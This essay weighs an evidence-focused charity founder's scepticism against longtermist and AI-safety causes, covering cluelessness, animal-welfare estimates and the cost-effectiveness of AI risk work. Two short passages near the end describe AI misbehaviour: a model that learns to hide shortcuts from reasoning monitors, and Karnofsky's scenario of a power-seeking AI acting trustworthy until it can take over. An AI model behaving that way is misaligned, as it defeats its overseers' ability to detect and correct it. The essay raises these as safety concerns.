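Feedback covers only the effects you measure, which may be a small part of the total. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this problem cluelessness and divides it into two kinds. The first, simple cluelessness, need not worry anyone. If you stop to chat with a friend, you slightly change whom you both meet later, and eventually which children are born. One of them could be a great scientist or a tyrant, but you have no more reason to expect either if you stop than if you walk on, so the possibilities cancel out.

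Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when you have reasons to expect good long-term effects and reasons to expect bad ones, but don't know how to weigh them. For example, faster economic growth might make people more patient and cooperative, but it might also worsen climate change. These reasons aren't symmetrical, so you can't assume they cancel out.

A writer on the forum used this distinction to ask why people who value the future still judge charities by their direct effects. The writer imagined a hotel with 1,000 guests and a control room whose buttons affect all of them. You can easily learn what each button does to the guest in room 327, but it would be odd to choose a button based only on its effect on that guest. In 2024 the writer added a note saying they no longer endorsed much of the post, which now seemed to them overconfident in places and confused in others.

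The hotel example is still good, but it doesn't cover the case where you can't learn anything about the other rooms. The writer wanted more research on long-term effects and claimed that we have a better idea of OpenAI's long-term effects than of a malaria charity's, because people have thought about them more. Savoie would want to know how anyone had checked those ideas, since people can think about something for years and still get it wrong.

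Long-term effects may also fade, or our forecasts of them may deserve little weight. The researcher David Bernard used data from randomised trials to estimate how much less reliable forecasts become over longer periods. In Bernard's preferred version, a predicted benefit keeps a tenth of its value if it is 561 years away and a hundredth if it is about 6,200 years away. On that curve, a steady benefit that lasts a million years is worth only about 600 years of undiscounted benefit. The first century supplies about 60 of those 600 years, so the later years together are worth about nine times as much as the first century, even after losing more than 99.9% of their value. Other assumptions give very different curves, but discounting forecasts in this way does not automatically justify ignoring the distant future.

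Savoie responds briefly to cluelessness in *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization*. He thinks some actions look good on almost any assumptions: "No utopias involve children eating lead paint." This is persuasive about lead poisoning itself but less so about the further effects of preventing it. Children without lead in their blood learn better and earn more, which adds to economic growth, and there are long-term reasons both for and against growth.

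Longtermists can also use the argument, since no utopias involve engineered plagues either. Savoie might agree, as he told Greenberg that AIM was looking at pandemic preparedness. His argument gives a good reason to prefer actions that many moral views support, but it does not show that global health has better long-term effects than work aimed at the long term.

### The evidence for animal charities

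AIM's animal charities make Savoie's demand for evidence look less consistent. He told Greenberg that there are plenty of randomised trials on how to help humans but not many on how to help cows. Even a perfect trial would not show how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a child's.

Animal charities get feedback on some of their work. Groups that campaign against cages can find out within a few years whether companies kept their promises. *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland* estimates that five campaigns affected roughly 136 animals, or 32 years of farmed animal life, per dollar. It converts these numbers into an amount of suffering using AIM's suffering-adjusted days, which account for the species and the intensity of pain. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, used the same measure in 2024. In *Highlights from Our 2024 Charity Evaluations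 AMA*, it said that the measure was helpful but did not always produce a meaningful result, partly because reliable data were missing.

The weights are open to dispute too. In a comment on *Announcing ACE's 2025 Charity Recommendations*, a reader objected that the evaluators gave 45% weight to the view that excruciating pain is only about seven times as intense as "hurtful" pain. No campaign's results will settle how the intensities of the two compare.

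So Savoie can't be asking for trials and agreed measurements in every case. The most sensible reading is that he wants visible results for the factual part of a claim and tolerates disagreement about the moral part. That standard would include cage-free campaigns and some longtermist work, such as asteroid surveys, whose finds can be counted.

### The dispute over AIM's own estimates

Savoie rejected 379 as a multiple for AIM's best animal charities. The figure came from an AIM report on family planning, which estimated that each dollar would spare animals 377 "welfare points" because a smaller population would eat less meat. Grilo treated 100 points as equal to one year of healthy human life, which gives 3.77 years per dollar, 379 times the roughly 0.00994 years that GiveWell's top charities achieve. Savoie objected that AIM's welfare points were much less certain than its health estimates.

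Grilo (2024), in *Ambitious Impact's cost-effectiveness estimates suggest the best interventions in animal welfare*, then compared AIM's estimates for all the charities it had recommended. AIM confirmed that its welfare points accounted for the chance that an animal is not sentient, but ignored differences in how much sentient animals can suffer or enjoy, so in effect a sentient shrimp counted as much as a human. Grilo corrected for this with Rethink Priorities' figures, and the animal charities still had better cost-effectiveness estimates.

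| Point of comparison | Animal charities' advantage |
|---|---|
| Near the bottom of each group (5th percentile) | 48.7 times |
| Median | 18.1 times |
| Mean | 4.6 times |
| Near the top of each group (95th percentile) | 2 times |

A tenfold cut of the kind Savoie described brings the median advantage down to 1.8, which is close enough to justify supporting both causes. Grilo replied that such a large cut makes sense only if you were already confident that animal charities are much less cost-effective, and he saw no reason for that confidence. Grilo, who wants to help chickens, is making the same complaint about narrow priors as the longtermists.

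The exchange also shows that criticism can reveal mistakes that results can't. AIM could have run its shrimp charities for decades without learning from them that the points it used overrated shrimp. Grilo found the problem by reading AIM's published estimates and asking about them. Longtermists can check each other's work the same way.

### Whether saving lives harms animals

Grilo next argued, in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants* (December 2024), that people whose lives charities save will go on to eat meat, and that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh the good. The post named eight AIM charities. Grilo estimated that the average Nigerian's diet causes suffering to poultry and farmed fish and shrimp equal to 2.31 times the value of the person's own happiness. The figure was 5.17 for India and 34.6 for China.

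A GiveWell employee, giving a personal view, said he would reject any weight for animals that made it bad to save children, though he had no rigorous philosophical defence of this. He offered AIM a different defence, that its health charities do a lot of good if animals matter little and its animal charities do a lot of good if animals matter a great deal. Grilo objected that a good portfolio does not excuse the harmful charities in it. That objection is fair if AIM can tell which charities are harmful, but AIM has a portfolio because it can't tell.

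Grilo's numbers depend heavily on assumptions about how bad different kinds of pain are. In an earlier post, Grilo assumed that one severe kind was 100 times as bad as "hurtful" pain. A commenter changed the 100 to 10 and found that ordinary broiler chickens then had lives worth living. On that assumption, eating more chicken would be good for chickens overall, and the objection would become an argument for saving lives.

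Grilo's conclusion changed within eight months. Grilo (2025), in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way*, also counted soil animals such as ants, mites and nematodes. More people need more farmland, which reduces the number of these animals, and Grilo thinks their lives are bad on balance, so saving human lives now looked very good for animals. In a later discussion, Grilo estimated that this effect was from 41.5 times to 263 million times as large as the benefit to the people GiveWell's charities help, depending on how welfare varies with the number of neurons.

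Savoie has good reason to keep such unstable estimates out of his decisions, but he then doesn't know whether the total effect is good. Grilo's figure for Nigeria would fall below AIM's 10% cut-off for side effects if AIM divided it by about 23, a discount within the range Savoie has defended.

But AIM has not applied the rule evenly. Grilo searched its 16 global health reports and found three that credited family planning with sparing animals and none that counted harm to animals from saving lives. Savoie replied that he is much less sure that saving lives increases the population than that family planning reduces it, and cited David Roodman's review for GiveWell. Roodman found that where women have about two children each, parents whose child is saved tend to have one fewer later, so the population hardly changes. In places like Niger and Mali, where families are larger, each life saved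 prevents only a third to a half of a birth. This is a good reason for AIM to expect a smaller effect from saving lives than from family planning, but in countries with large families it does not justify counting the effect for family planning and ignoring it for saving lives.

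## Whether the argument holds against work on AI risk

### What Savoie has said about AI

Savoie has said little in public about AI. His clearest statements are in a forum thread, *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* (2023). A user argued that AI safety, the effort to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm, had far more talented applicants than jobs, and asked who would start new organisations to employ them. The user also worried that applicants who couldn't find safety jobs would end up helping to make AI more powerful.

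Savoie replied that AIM did not expect to work on AI, however much money was available, and that it had repeatedly been offered funding to do so. He named four organisations that had tried something similar or were still trying. He thought it more interesting to ask why other incubators had produced so little, given all the money and unused talent in the field.

Elliot Davies, another user, thought this avoided the real issue and asked whether Savoie simply doubted that AI safety was important. Savoie answered that none of AIM's staff, himself included, named AI as their top cause. He said their reasons varied but clustered around "something close to epistemic scepticism", and that his own view was in line with that. Davies pointed out that a cause can be important without being anyone's favourite, and asked directly whether Savoie believed AI safety was an important area for effective altruists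 to work on. Savoie did not reply to this in the thread.

The unanswered question matters because Savoie wants the movement to keep about five top causes, and AI safety could be second on every AIM employee's list and still score 0%. The staff figure is also weak evidence about how serious a problem AI is, since someone who thinks it is the world's biggest problem is unlikely to take a job at an organisation that works on health and animals.

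Savoie does not seem to have given a fuller answer since. Neither *My Career Plan*, which explains his move into philanthropy, nor *Everything is neglected*, a post from the same month, mentions AI. In the second post, he argues that you can make almost any cause look underfunded by comparing it with a richer one, so donors should compare only the causes they might really support. As a rough guide, he suggests that the most neglected group is usually the one at the edge of your moral concern, which for him is shrimp.

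A longtermist could use this guide too. Savoie accepts that people in the far future matter, and they are at or beyond the edge of most donors' concern. But he says donors should also consider the evidence, the chance of progress and cost-effectiveness, and his doubts about longtermist work concern these three criteria.

### The dispute over an AI safety incubator

In 2024 the user who started the thread complained that AIM had launched a programme for for-profit companies before trying to help AI safety. The user suspected that some people knew why longtermist incubators struggle but were keeping quiet to avoid shaming anyone.

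Several people found this unsurprising, because they thought AIM didn't rate AI safety as a top cause and its staff and donors had made sacrifices for the causes it did work on. One person added that new AI safety groups seemed to find money more easily than new health or animal charities, and gave the example of Redwood Research, which raised more than $20 million in roughly its first two years. Another doubted that the field lacked organisations, because a new one would compete with the others for the few people able to manage research. Someone also pointed out that Training for Good, a charity AIM had incubated, had ended up running two AI fellowships.

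In Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators*, Savoie had already given a reason to help companies. He guessed that fewer than 5% of people are suited to founding a charity, but perhaps 20% to founding a company. A business incubator can also do well even if only one company in ten succeeds. If the founders pledge some of their profits, the money could support charities that are two to five years old, which he considers the hardest age to fund. So the programme may have been a way to fund AIM's existing causes, and doesn't necessarily mean that AIM thought start-ups were more important than AI safety.

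In the 2023 thread, Savoie recommended the same post, which is mostly a warning, to people wondering about AI incubators. He thinks a charity that gets nine out of ten key decisions right will often still fail to have much impact, so an incubator that offers a lighter version of AIM's help loses most of the benefit. He would ask anyone planning an incubator how many successful projects they had founded and how good they were at choosing people. He also advises them to start with a field they know very well, as AIM did, and believes 19 out of 20 people would do better to start a direct project.

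This advice gives AIM, whose staff know health and animals, a good reason to stay out of AI even if AI is the best cause, but it gives AI specialists no reason to do the same. A participant in the 2023 thread mentioned Catalyze Impact, a new incubator for AI safety research groups.

The best evidence on what happens when longtermists try to start new projects comes from the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran from April 2020 to May 2021 with money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. More than 250 people answered its survey of possible founders, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. Ten people joined a ten-week fellowship that cost about $80,000. At the end, three teams or individuals were offered funding. Only one accepted, to study practical measures such as cleaner air and preparation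 for nuclear war.

The project also tried to match 15 ideas with founders, but only one got as far as having its adviser assess candidates. The organisers had expected to find a list of well-researched ideas, like the ones AIM gives its founders, but found almost none that experts broadly supported. They also found hardly any that suited an ordinary start-up approach, with a product, a quick path to growth and good feedback.

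They also worried about harm. An investor in a failed start-up loses the investment, but they thought a bad longtermist project could do as much harm as a good one does good, or more. A commenter found this too cautious and thought that demanding experience in both fields would keep out the people an incubator should develop. GiveWell's founders, for example, had not founded anything like it before. Leung answered that she wanted founders to think carefully about harm, but would still support a risky project if its expected value stayed high and the founder had sensible ways to reduce the danger.

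These results support Savoie's point that money and willing applicants aren't enough, but they are weaker evidence against AI safety as a cause. The project covered every kind of longtermist work, and it closed mainly because its staff left for other things. Its organisers still concluded that somebody should probably run such incubators, preferably specialised ones led by people with experience in a single field such as AI.

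### Risk within present lifetimes

An AI catastrophe might happen within decades, so people can want to prevent one without counting, as longtermists do, those who may live thousands of years from now. Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He points out that if such an AI turned on humanity, it could kill "you and everyone you know".

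Cotra's figures are for when the technology will arrive, and the chance that it kills everyone is a separate and more disputed number. If that chance is 10% and seven billion people are alive, the figure Alexander uses, the expected loss is 700 million lives. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be seven lives, and spending $30 million to remove the entire risk would do far less good than spending it on malaria nets. So a 10% risk is nothing like Pascal's mugging, in which the danger is almost certainly imaginary.

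The donor still needs to know how much of the risk the money would remove. Alexander calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through charities of the kind GiveWell recommends. If the total risk is 10%, a $30 million project would match those charities if it removed 1/100,000 of that risk.

| Share of a 10% risk removed by $30 million | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
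|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 700,000 | $43 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7,000 | $4,300 |
| 1 in 10 million | 70 | $430,000 |

Nobody can measure which row is right, because there will be only one transition to advanced AI and no one can compare a world that funded the project with one that didn't. Alexander himself says we can't reliably calculate chances as low as one in a million, though he expects $30 million could achieve much more than that. Savoie's doubts about whether anyone can affect the outcome therefore still apply even if the danger is large.

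Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. If you count only people alive today and accept a 10% risk of catastrophe, that works out to about $143 per life saved, roughly 30 times as cost-effective as bed nets. At their cautious figure of 0.1%, it is about $14,300 per life, and nets are more than three times as cost-effective. So someone who leaves out future generations has to defend a much higher risk estimate than 0.1% to favor AI work over nets.

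Leaving out future people makes the argument easier to believe but more vulnerable to Savoie's discount. An advantage of 30 times would survive a tenfold cut, but not the thousandfold cut he sometimes thinks necessary. Longtermist estimates can survive a cut that large because they count trillions of future people.

Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project, which advises donors, reached a more favourable conclusion in a discussion started by Barnes (2023) in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*. Moss said that in his group's rough calculations, preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat even when they counted only the next ten years. He thinks people believe global health wins in the near term because a respected evaluator looked for causes with highly developed evidence and picked the best of those. In his view, many other projects can compete with nets if donors don't require near-certainty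 that a donation will do some good.

Moss added that this holds only for people who are comfortable with expected values and wide uncertainty, and Savoie is not one of them. Moss's group had also not compared catastrophe prevention with animal welfare. Barnes guessed that helping farmed animals does more for those alive today than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, because such a catastrophe is so hard to prevent, but he hadn't calculated this. The comparison matters for Savoie because, on Grilo's figures, the typical animal charity that AIM recommended was 18 times as cost-effective as the typical health charity. An AI project that is more cost-effective than malaria nets may therefore still not beat AIM's best work.

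Concern for people alive today could lead someone to want AI sooner. MacAskill, replying to Alexander, warned that people who worry about AI because it endangers them might decide that its benefits to them, such as a very long and happy life, outweigh a small risk of disaster, and so want to speed it up. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thought in the discussion with Barnes that faster AI could be better than safer AI on some narrow views of what matters to people now living. So the argument from present lifetimes supports safety work only if the risk is high enough, or if people lose little enough by waiting.

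### Whether AI safety now has feedback

Holden Karnofsky, whose early GiveWell posts set out much of the scepticism that Savoie draws on, now works on AI safety at Anthropic. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the field had completely changed. For years, people in it had mostly theorised about alignment, the problem of making an AI act as its designers intend, or tried to persuade others to worry about it. They got little feedback and often found the work frustrating. Karnofsky said there were now many practical projects with clear goals, in which people could tell whether they had solved the problem, and he listed 39 that he wanted to see.

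Holden Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is its president and one of its founders. He told Rob Wiblin that nobody could see him as independent, wherever he worked. But other people can check the list of projects.

Karnofsky compared the AI safety work he wants with the campaigns against cages for hens, which Open Philanthropy funded while he was there. The campaigners stopped trying to persuade shoppers one at a time and instead asked companies for a change that was cheap for them and helped a lot of animals. Pledges spread quickly, and he thinks companies have kept about half of them, maybe more. He wants safety researchers to find measures that are just as cheap, so AI companies can adopt them without falling behind their competitors.

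This is a good comparison to put to Savoie, because AIM's animal work includes campaigns of this kind. In both cases you can check whether a company kept its promise. But you can also see how a hen lives after a farmer takes it out of a cage, whereas if an AI company adopts a safety measure and no disaster follows, you don't know whether the measure prevented one.

Feedback on technical work can also come quickly. If researchers can measure how often a model lies to its users, they can try a training method, check the result and try another. Savoie wants a health charity to work in much the same way, but the researchers don't have to wait months for results.

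That works only for faults that researchers already know how to measure. Deciding which faults matter most is harder, and a donor choosing between two safety proposals can't look up which would do more to prevent a catastrophe.

A good score can also mislead. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it may only learn to stop mentioning them. The score improves either way, but in the second case the shortcuts remain and are harder to spot.

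AIM's charities can have the same problem when they count the people they reach instead of the people they help. But a health charity can usually pay for a larger study that measures deaths or illness directly. AI safety researchers can test whether a current model lies or cheats, but they can't run a trial to see whether a far more capable future model will try to take over.

Karnofsky told Wiblin that a power-seeking AI might do best by avoiding any suspicious behaviour. It could be helpful and honest for years while people trusted it with more and more, and try to take power only when nobody could stop it. He said this would put people who worry about alignment in "an almost impossible position", because they would have no bad behaviour to show anyone. The AI would pass every test, just as a safe AI would be expected to.

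People also dispute whether some safety work helps at all. Critics of Anthropic believe that it speeds up the race by competing to build the best models, which may cancel out the value of its research. Karnofsky replied that most of Anthropic's rivals don't want to slow down, so they would welcome its departure. He would like slower AI progress and accepted that it would slow a little if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, but he thought the overall effect would be bad. Even if all 39 projects had excellent feedback, that wouldn't settle this dispute.

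If Karnofsky has described the field correctly, Savoie could no longer fairly say that people working on AI safety get no feedback. Some of their projects would meet his standard for cage-free campaigns, which is that supporters can see whether the campaign achieved its immediate goal. He could still say that nobody knows how much such successes reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and a donor's row in the table depends on that amount.

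### MacAskill's proposal for the movement

MacAskill went beyond defending AI safety in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), arguing that the movement should take on the job of making the transition to a society with AGI go well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He rejected both letting effective altruism fade away and going back to global health and animals as responses to rapid AI progress.

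He kept health, farmed animals and AI safety on his list of causes but added many more, including the welfare of AI systems, the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, and the rules for settling space. He suggested that perhaps 15% of the movement's members should work mainly on causes outside the usual ones for now, with that share rising to 30% or more. He also suggested that about half of the movement's online debate should be about the transition.

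Part of the proposal fits Savoie's reasoning surprisingly well. Savoie thinks the first charity in a field usually does more good than the tenth, and MacAskill argues similarly for the newer AI causes. MacAskill says AI safety already has training programmes and jobs that can pay around $1 million a year including shares, while almost nobody is entering several of the newer areas. Savoie also wants the movement to be ready to add a cause it may have missed.

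They differ on evidence. The newer areas have fewer measurable results than AI safety, and MacAskill admits that these areas don't yet have the organisations to take in many people. He expects most interested people to pursue other careers for now and switch later. An incubator like AIM would struggle there for the same reasons the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project did, a shortage of experienced founders and vetted ideas. Research and small trial projects make more sense at this stage than a batch of new charities.

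MacAskill thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass humans within ten years, and he plans to keep his own focus for the next five years and then reassess. Savoie similarly advises founders to set a date for reconsidering a project.

One of MacAskill's points applies to Savoie's charities whatever Savoie thinks of AI safety. MacAskill says that AI is better understood as a set of predictions about the world than as a separate cause, and that even people who work on poverty should ask how the AI transition could benefit the poor. Part of the benefit of preventing lead poisoning, for example, is higher earnings decades later. Any estimate of those earnings assumes something about AI, even if only that work and wages will continue much as before.
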